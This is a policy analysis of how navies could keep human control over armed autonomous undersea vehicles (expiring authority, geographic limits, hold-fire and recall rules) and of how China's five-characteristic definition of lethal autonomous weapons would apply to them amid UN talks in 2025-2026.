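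**Authority that expires** limits how long a vehicle can act on an old decision. If a ceasefire begins at a random moment during a ten-day permission to attack, the permission has five days left on average. If headquarters renews the permission daily instead, the average is 12 hours. The vehicle can stay silent because it only has to receive the renewals. If headquarters sends each renewal three times, with an 80% chance of reception each time, the vehicle receives it on 99% of days. Over ten days, the chance of at least one lapse is about 8%. The drawback is that a lapse may leave the vehicle disarmed when a real target passes.

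**Geographic limits** restrict which vessels the vehicle can attack, but they depend on accurate navigation. If the vehicle's position estimate could be off by up to 4 km and its torpedo can run 5 km, the vehicle has to stay 9 km inside the boundary to be sure the torpedo stays inside as well. Nowhere in a strip 10 km wide is that far from both edges, so the navy would need a strip more than 18 km wide, a shorter torpedo run or better navigation.

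**A hold-fire link-loss rule**, set before launch, bars the vehicle from attacking when contact fails, so an opponent may be able to protect a target by jamming. Designers also have to define loss of contact carefully, because a vehicle may be out of contact most of the time. One workable definition is that contact has failed if no valid reply arrives within a fixed time after the vehicle requests permission to attack.

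From 2012 to 2023, American policy required something similar of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed craft. If communications failed, the weapon could select only targets that an operator had already chosen. The 2023 directive omits this rule, but it requires a weapon to stop or ask for more input if it cannot keep within the commander's limits of time and place. The U.S. Department of Defense adds, however, that minimising failures does not mean never engaging a target.

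A rule in orders is easier to change than a limit built into the weapon. An inspector could not tell from an armed vehicle's abilities what its orders allow.

**One-way recall** can use the low-frequency radio that already reaches crewed submarines. The vehicle has to carry a suitable antenna and keep listening, and headquarters gets no confirmation. Recall is more dangerous than expiring authority when a message fails to arrive, because a vehicle that misses a recall carries on, while one that misses a renewal stops attacking.

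Short codes make both recall and activation vulnerable to false messages. Suppose a receiver gets one bit every 100 seconds and checks the latest 16 bits each time. If noise decodes as random bits, a given 16-bit code will appear by chance about five times a year. With a 32-bit code, the chance of a false match falls to about one in 14,000 per year, but the code takes 53 minutes to send. A real receiver could also reject weak signals, but a code short enough to send an order quickly may still be too short to arm a weapon safely.

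An opponent could also record a genuine order and retransmit it, so each code should work only once. A 128-bit authentication tag, which lets the vehicle check who sent the message, adds 0.13 seconds at 1 kbit/s but more than three and a half hours at 0.01 bit/s.

**Keeping weapons on crewed vessels** lets the uncrewed vehicle search while a crew decides whether to fire, but the crew must be close enough to hit a target. A torpedo launched from 30 km away at 20 metres per second needs 25 minutes to reach the target's original position, and a target moving at 10 metres per second covers 15 km in that time. Moving closer gives the crew a better shot and a chance to check the contact with their own sonar, but exposes them to the danger that the uncrewed vehicle was supposed to face.

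| Option | If an opponent jams the link | If a false message gets through | If the vehicle misidentifies the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-report approval | No attack | Could approve an attack | Headquarters may recognise a friendly boat |
| Expiring authority | Lapses without a renewal | Could extend it | No protection until it expires |
| Geographic limits | Still apply | Could shift the area, or the vehicle's position estimate | Protect vessels outside the area |
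| Hold-fire rule | No attack | Could imitate a working link | No protection while the link works |
| One-way recall | Attack may go ahead | Could disarm the vehicle | Helps only if someone notices in time |
| Weapons on crewed vessels | The crew may miss the target | Could draw the crew into a trap | The crew may be able to check |

A navy could keep all five parts of human control to some degree by combining a daily renewal, a wide safety margin at the boundary and approval of each contact report. A person still could not stop a torpedo that had left the vehicle, and the navy would give up many of the ambushes that make an armed patrol attractive.

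### Whether authorisation before launch is enough

Horowitz argues that human judgment before launch is what matters, because people already accept weapons they cannot call back. He imagines an air-to-air missile that uses AI to find its target after communications have failed. A commander has authorised force and an operator has launched the missile, just as with existing radar-guided missiles, and the only difference is a smarter seeker. He extends the argument to uncrewed aircraft that a commander sends to attack enemy bombers, provided tests have shown that the aircraft can recognise bombers accurately.

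The argument has some force under water. Horowitz thinks it is easier to show that software can target ships and aircraft accurately than to show that it can judge whether a person is a combatant. He also expects autonomous weapons to work best in "cleaner" surroundings. A deep-water area with few vessels could be cleaner in this sense than a city, although the sonar data there may be much worse than the sensor data from a city.

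The best counterargument is that authorising a weapon differs from deciding on an attack. Anews explains that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where. That person cannot assess civilian harm around an unknown target or notice that a neutral submarine has arrived. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes humanitarian law, wants a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons. On this view, a missile that flies for a few minutes is a poor precedent for a vehicle that searches for targets for days.

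The second argument is stronger for the ten-day patrol. Authorisation before launch works for a torpedo because the commander has chosen a particular target and little can change in four minutes. It might also work for a seabed vehicle that headquarters activates for an hour against a fleet it is tracking. It works much less well when the orders specify only a class of target, because the vehicle cannot identify a target's nationality by sound and the commander's information may be almost two weeks old. Better software would reduce classification errors, but it would not let the vehicle receive news of a ceasefire.

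The two sides also disagree about responsibility. Horowitz holds that the commander who authorises the mission is accountable for its results. NDTV reports that American targeting guidance likewise makes commanders responsible for the "priorities, effects, and timing" of attacks, whatever automated tools they use. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, warns that autonomous weapons could erode accountability.

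How much blame a designated commander can fairly bear for a vehicle's error depends partly on whether the error was foreseeable. A commander who sends out a vehicle despite known classification errors may be reckless. If a well-tested vehicle makes an error that nobody could have foreseen, a court might find no individual guilty of a crime, but the state would still be responsible for what its armed forces did.

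To hold anyone responsible, another country would first have to establish whose vehicle fired. In his 2026 testimony, Horowitz writes that UUVs can operate with "plausible deniability" below the threshold of armed conflict. A navy that values this deniability has a reason to leave its vehicles unmarked and keep its records secret, but investigators would need those markings and records to establish responsibility.

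## China's stated position on lethal autonomous weapons

Sun Xiaobo, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department, told a UN committee in October 2026 that "humans must remain the ultimate responsible actors," according to China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026). He also said that weapon systems must remain under human control. Whether China would accept a ban on an armed vehicle that its operators cannot contact depends on how it defines the weapons it wants to prohibit.

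A lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) selects and attacks targets without further human action, though states dispute the exact definition. States discuss LAWS mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols that ban or restrict particular weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a new rule. A group of government experts works on proposals, and a review conference held about every five years decides what to do with them.

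### From a ban on use to two categories of weapon

On 13 April 2018, China's delegation told the expert group it wanted a new protocol to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. It stressed that the ban should be "limited to use only", according to CNAS's *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018). On the same day, the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. A ban on use alone would allow such a contest, because countries could still develop, test and store the weapons.

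For an armed undersea vehicle, the effect of a ban on use also depends on when use begins. If it begins when the vehicle leaves port with permission to attack, the ban would prohibit the patrol itself. If it begins when the vehicle fires a torpedo, a navy could keep such vehicles at sea for years without violating the ban.

China published a position paper a few days before this announcement. Lawfare, an American website on law and security, noted that the paper described autonomous weapons very narrowly and did not include support for a binding agreement.

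In December 2021, China submitted a position paper on military artificial intelligence to the convention's sixth review conference. Xinhua (2021) reported that China's disarmament ambassador, Li Song, called it the country's first proposal for regulating the military uses of AI. According to China Daily, the paper urges countries to develop military AI prudently and keep their weapon systems under human control. South China Morning Post's *Time to set global rules for AI warfare* adds that Li opposed using AI to seek "absolute military superiority". Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) counted China among 40 countries calling for new law, but with the qualification "on use only".

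China set out its definition in more detail in its August 2022 *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. The paper proposed dividing autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which would be banned, and "acceptable" ones, which would be regulated.

### The five characteristics

China lists five basic characteristics of an unacceptable system:

- **Lethality:** it has "sufficient lethal payload (charge) and means".
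- **Autonomy:** people neither intervene nor exercise control at any point in "the entire process" of carrying out a task.
- **Impossibility for termination:** "once started, there is no way to terminate the operation".
- **Indiscriminate killing:** it kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets".
- **Evolution:** it learns by itself from its surroundings and expands its abilities "in a degree exceeding human expectations".

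The 2018 paper had almost the same list. According to Lawfare, it used the phrase "indiscriminate effect" and referred to the inability to terminate "the device" instead of "the operation". More importantly, the five characteristics described LAWS in general in 2018, so a weapon that lacked one of them could fall outside the discussion altogether. Since 2022 they have described only the unacceptable weapons, and China accepts that others need regulation too.

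### Whether all five must hold together

China proposes a treaty ban only for weapons "with all of the five characteristics". It suggests following the example of the 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons. That protocol prohibits using or transferring these weapons but does not expressly prohibit developing them, which fits China's earlier preference for a ban on use.

A weapon with all five characteristics is a candidate for the ban, but China does not say that a weapon with only four is acceptable. China also introduces the list with "include but not limited to", which could mean either that a weapon needs further characteristics before a ban applies or that other characteristics could also make a weapon unacceptable.

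China's description of acceptable weapons is much more demanding. They may be highly autonomous, but they must always be under human control and comply with humanitarian law, and people must be able to suspend them "at any time". A weapon that nobody can suspend but that does not evolve fits neither description, although China writes as if every autonomous weapon fits one or the other.

China's position therefore has two plausible readings. On the *all-five reading*, the ban covers only weapons with all five characteristics. On the *two-category reading*, any autonomous weapon that fails the test for acceptable weapons is unacceptable, so the ban should cover it. The all-five reading is the better guide to what China would sign, because it follows the only passage that mentions a legal prohibition. The two-category reading gives more weight to China's promises about human control.

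### A vehicle with a timer and a boundary

These readings differ widely when applied to the hypothetical patrol. Suppose the vehicle again has permission to attack any submerged submarine in its patrol strip. A timer disarms it after ten days, and its software holds fire whenever it calculates that it is outside the strip. Nobody can contact it before the timer runs out.

| Characteristic | Does the vehicle have it? | Reason |
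|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Yes | It carries torpedoes |
| Autonomy | Probably | Nobody intervenes between launch and return |
| Impossibility for termination | Disputable | The timer can end the operation, but a person cannot |
| Indiscriminate killing | Probably not | It attacks only one class of target in one area |
| Evolution | No, if engineers fix the software before launch | It does not gain new abilities at sea |

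Whether a vehicle counts as autonomous depends on how the task is defined. If the task is the whole patrol, a single scheduled contact on the fifth day might mean that human control was not absent during "the entire process", even if the vehicle attacked on the ninth day without human approval. If each attack is a separate task, that contact would not count as control over the attack. One could also argue that people exercised control by setting the vehicle's area and timer, though they did so before the task began.

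The timer matters most for termination. China does not specify whether a person must be able to end the operation or whether it is enough that the operation will eventually end. A timer satisfies only the second, weaker requirement. If a ceasefire came on the second day, a vehicle with a ten-day timer could keep attacking for eight more days.

The vehicle is limited to a set area and class of target, so it is hard to call it indiscriminate in China's sense of attacking "regardless of conditions". It may still attack a neutral submarine, or fire outside the strip if its navigation has drifted. Those would be errors in applying its limits, and China's wording describes a machine that has none.

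Evolution is the easiest characteristic to avoid. The Submarine Academy's software for judging firing positions, for example, learned from simulated attacks beforehand. If a navy installed a fixed version of such software, the vehicle would lack this characteristic no matter how many decisions it made alone. Even software that kept learning at sea might not exceed "human expectations", a limit that is difficult to test. China itself asks for more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution.

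| Weapon | All-five reading | Two-category reading |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle with its timer and boundary | Not banned | Banned, because nobody can suspend it |
| The same vehicle without the timer or boundary | Not banned if its software is fixed | Banned |
| The vehicle with a radio receiver for recall | Not banned | Acceptable only if the recall is prompt and reliable |
| A vehicle that must get approval for each attack | Not banned | Probably acceptable until it fires |
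| A homing torpedo after its guidance wire breaks | Not banned | Banned on a literal reading, if it counts as autonomous |

If the proposed ban covers only weapons with all five characteristics, the vehicle would fall outside it even without the timer and the boundary, because its software doesn't evolve. The ban therefore gives a navy no reason to install these safeguards, though they may be valuable.

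The two-category reading has the opposite problem because it could outlaw homing torpedoes, which navies have used for decades and China probably did not mean to ban. China may regard them as automatic rather than autonomous, a distinction it asks the expert group to make but does not define. It might then claim that a vehicle with fixed software and preset limits is automatic too.

The "at any time" condition is also hard to meet under water, because a recall by low-frequency radio can take nearly an hour to arrive, whereas a torpedo may hit its target within minutes. Taken literally, China's standard for acceptable weapons is stricter than the American requirement for appropriate human judgment, which a commander may be able to meet before launch.

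### China's reasons and its critics

China gives several reasons for a narrow definition. It says that the technology in these weapons also has civilian uses, and that a wider discussion would produce more disagreement and make any result less likely. It also argues that the convention was never meant to prohibit all conventional weapons, and that autonomy has legitimate purposes, such as reducing a weapon's dependence on "human and external resources" and helping it survive on a changing battlefield. This last argument would apply where underwater communication is poor, though China doesn't mention that case.

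China also divides an attack into observation, orientation, decision and action, the same cycle its engineers use. It argues that a weapon can be autonomous at some of these stages without having indiscriminate effects, and that a drone used only for reconnaissance raises no humanitarian concern. In its view, a general ban could therefore weaken countries' legitimate defences.

The argument is sound for a vehicle that only listens for submarines but weaker for one that also fires, because a misidentification at the observation stage leads to an attack on the wrong target if nobody checks it. China's proposed distinction between anti-equipment and anti-personnel weapons doesn't help much either, because a vehicle that hunts submarines might count as anti-equipment even though its target may have dozens of people aboard.

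Gerald Mako, a researcher affiliated with Cambridge, makes the main criticism in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026). He argues that requiring a weapon to have all five characteristics excludes many weapons that China and others are developing, even though these could still fail to distinguish civilians from combatants or to take adequate precautions. In his view, China's approach also allows a human to be only "on the loop" and makes it harder to establish who is responsible for an error.

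This criticism is convincing about the ban. An army is unlikely to want a weapon that it cannot stop, that attacks regardless of the target and that develops in ways its makers did not expect. Using a weapon that cannot distinguish between targets is already illegal, so the ban would add little to existing law. But Mako treats the five characteristics as the whole test for unacceptable weapons, overlooking the words "not limited to" and the strict conditions for acceptable weapons.

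The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses a much broader definition. Its *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) defines autonomous weapons as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. The vehicle on the patrol clearly fits this definition, with or without a timer. The definition only establishes which weapons are under discussion, and the ICRC would not necessarily ban all of them.

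Some European proposals might also permit the vehicle. In 2022, seven countries including France and Germany proposed outlawing weapons that operate "completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 6*. A navy could argue that its vehicle fell outside this ban because a commander had authorised the patrol and remained responsible for it. The European proposal would cover more weapons than China's definition does if a weapon must meet all five of China's criteria, since it doesn't require a weapon to evolve or kill indiscriminately. But the word "completely" still excludes weapons under partial human control.

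For weapons outside the ban, China would let each country choose its own measures according to its "national situation". It recommends training, risk reduction and human involvement throughout a weapon's life. Outsiders would find it difficult to check whether China followed this advice. As a party to Additional Protocol I, China must review the legality of new weapons, but according to the Lieber Institute article, it discloses very little about these reviews. Mako adds that other major powers are similarly secretive.

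### Statements and votes in 2025 and 2026

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said in an October 2025 statement to the General Assembly's disarmament committee that China supports negotiating a binding treaty "when the conditions are mature". According to the Lieber Institute article, these conditions include prior agreement on how to characterise the weapons and what the treaty should cover. The phrase lets China support a treaty in principle without committing to a date.

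On 6 November 2025, the same committee voted on draft resolution L.41, which called for completing the elements of an instrument before the 2026 review conference. It passed with 156 votes. China abstained, while the United States and Russia voted against. The abstention fits China's wish to agree on definitions first, but China also avoided opposing a measure that most countries supported.

Later that month, China's *Working paper* (2025) called the convention "the most appropriate forum" for discussing LAWS and asked for a balance between military needs and humanitarian concerns. It neither repeated nor withdrew the five characteristics. The forum has a practical advantage for China, because China can block any text it dislikes under the convention, whereas a treaty negotiated elsewhere might pass by majority vote.

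In May 2026, Meng Xiangqing, who led the Chinese delegation to the Shangri-La Dialogue, a security conference in Singapore, said that China opposes the "development and use" of lethal intelligent weapons that lack human control. This went further than China's 2018 position, which was to prohibit only use. Global Times' *China opposes devt and use of lethal intelligent weapons* also reports his view that the final decision over weapon systems must remain in human hands.

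Meng's statement would rule out the patrol with its timer and boundary if "final decision" means approving each attack, but not if a commander can make that decision before launch. Meng also repeated that China supports a binding treaty when conditions are mature, so his answer to a conference question is weak evidence of a new policy. Sun's statement in October was more cautious. He named four principles for military AI: human control, responsible use, differentiated regulation and inclusive consultation. "Differentiated regulation" resembles the tiered approach of the 2022 paper.

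### The expert group and the review conference

The expert group had a mandate to agree on elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", meaning without deciding whether it would be binding. Its chair read out this wording in the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. According to a United Nations transcript, he later told the conference's preparatory committee that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

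The agreed text includes a definition of LAWS, which had been one of the main points of dispute. news.at's *UN-Konferenz in Genf entscheidet bis Freitag, wie es bei Killerrobotern weitergeht* reports that 128 countries joined the consensus but did not publish the text at first. The article does not quote the definition, so it does not show whether China's five characteristics were kept. Agreement on a definition partly meets China's own condition for a treaty and makes it harder for China to argue that the time is not right.

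The seventh review conference met in Geneva from 16 November and finished early on 21 November. Farge (2026) reports in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* that around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. China was not among the seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, that had proposed starting formal treaty negotiations.

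The conference settled for two more years of talks. States agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, in the wording of the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Whether any accord will be binding is undecided.

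The available account of China's role is brief. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), relaying a Guardian report, lists China among the states that expressed "support or willingness" for a new protocol. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici"* draws on the same report, so it isn't independent confirmation. The list also includes European states in general, although the Guardian counts France and Germany among those that preferred a non-binding agreement. China's inclusion therefore doesn't establish that it would accept binding rules now, or what it would want them to prohibit.

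China's two categories may become more important in the coming talks. The conference's president, Julien Thöni, said the discussions would clarify which weapons states can prohibit and which they can only regulate. China proposed this division in 2022, and other countries have proposed versions of it. If the talks adopt China's reading, which would prohibit only weapons that have all five characteristics, a vehicle like the one on the patrol would be subject only to whatever regulation its own government chose.

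### Understandings with the United States

In November 2024, Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This political statement has no means of checking compliance and does not cover conventional torpedoes or mines. The same rule can't simply be extended to every torpedo launch, because national leaders keep the decision to use nuclear weapons to themselves, while navies routinely let captains decide on conventional attacks.

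An autonomous vehicle permitted to attack "any submarine" might use a conventional torpedo to sink one that carries nuclear missiles. The attack would not contradict the Lima statement, because it would not involve using a nuclear weapon, but the other country might see it as an attempt to destroy its nuclear forces.

Xi reached a broader understanding with President Donald Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, two days before the Geneva conference ended. US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said both sides agreed that "no major military operation" should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

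The Chinese account is less specific. Xinhua reported that Xi spoke of working together to ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), but the quoted words do not mention military operations. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has publicly explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

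Even Bessent's version of the understanding might allow the patrol, because a commander takes part in launching the operation by sending the vehicle out, and that version does not require anyone to approve the attack nine days later. But sinking a submarine could start a war, so the attack is arguably a major military action in itself, in which case a human would have to be involved in it too. The governments have not said which interpretation they hold.

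CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the United States and China agreed at their September summit to create a channel for AI-related incidents and to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications. If a Chinese vehicle attacked an American submarine by mistake, officials could use such a channel to explain what had happened, but they would first have to know about it, and a vehicle out of contact could not report the attack.

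### Rules for armed undersea vehicles

China's 2022 and 2025 papers do not mention undersea vehicles. Their general principles would apply to an armed UUV, but the papers set no maximum time without contact, no required navigation accuracy and no rule for when the communication link is lost. The 2025 paper discusses the humanitarian harm from landmines at length but does not cover weapons at sea.

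China's diplomatic papers are unlikely to contain rules for particular undersea vehicles. China uses them to tell other governments what it would accept in a treaty, whereas limits on a particular vehicle would normally be in military regulations, technical standards or the orders for its mission. China could have strict internal rules that it keeps secret, have no such rules, or let commanders set different limits for each mission.

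A search of published Chinese laws, military regulations and official journals can settle the question only if it finds a rule. Finding nothing would show at most that any such rule is not easy to find in public. It would reveal very little about firing orders, which every navy keeps secret. It would reveal somewhat more about general policy, because a government can publish such a policy without revealing what any vessel's orders allow, as the United States did with its directive on autonomous weapons.
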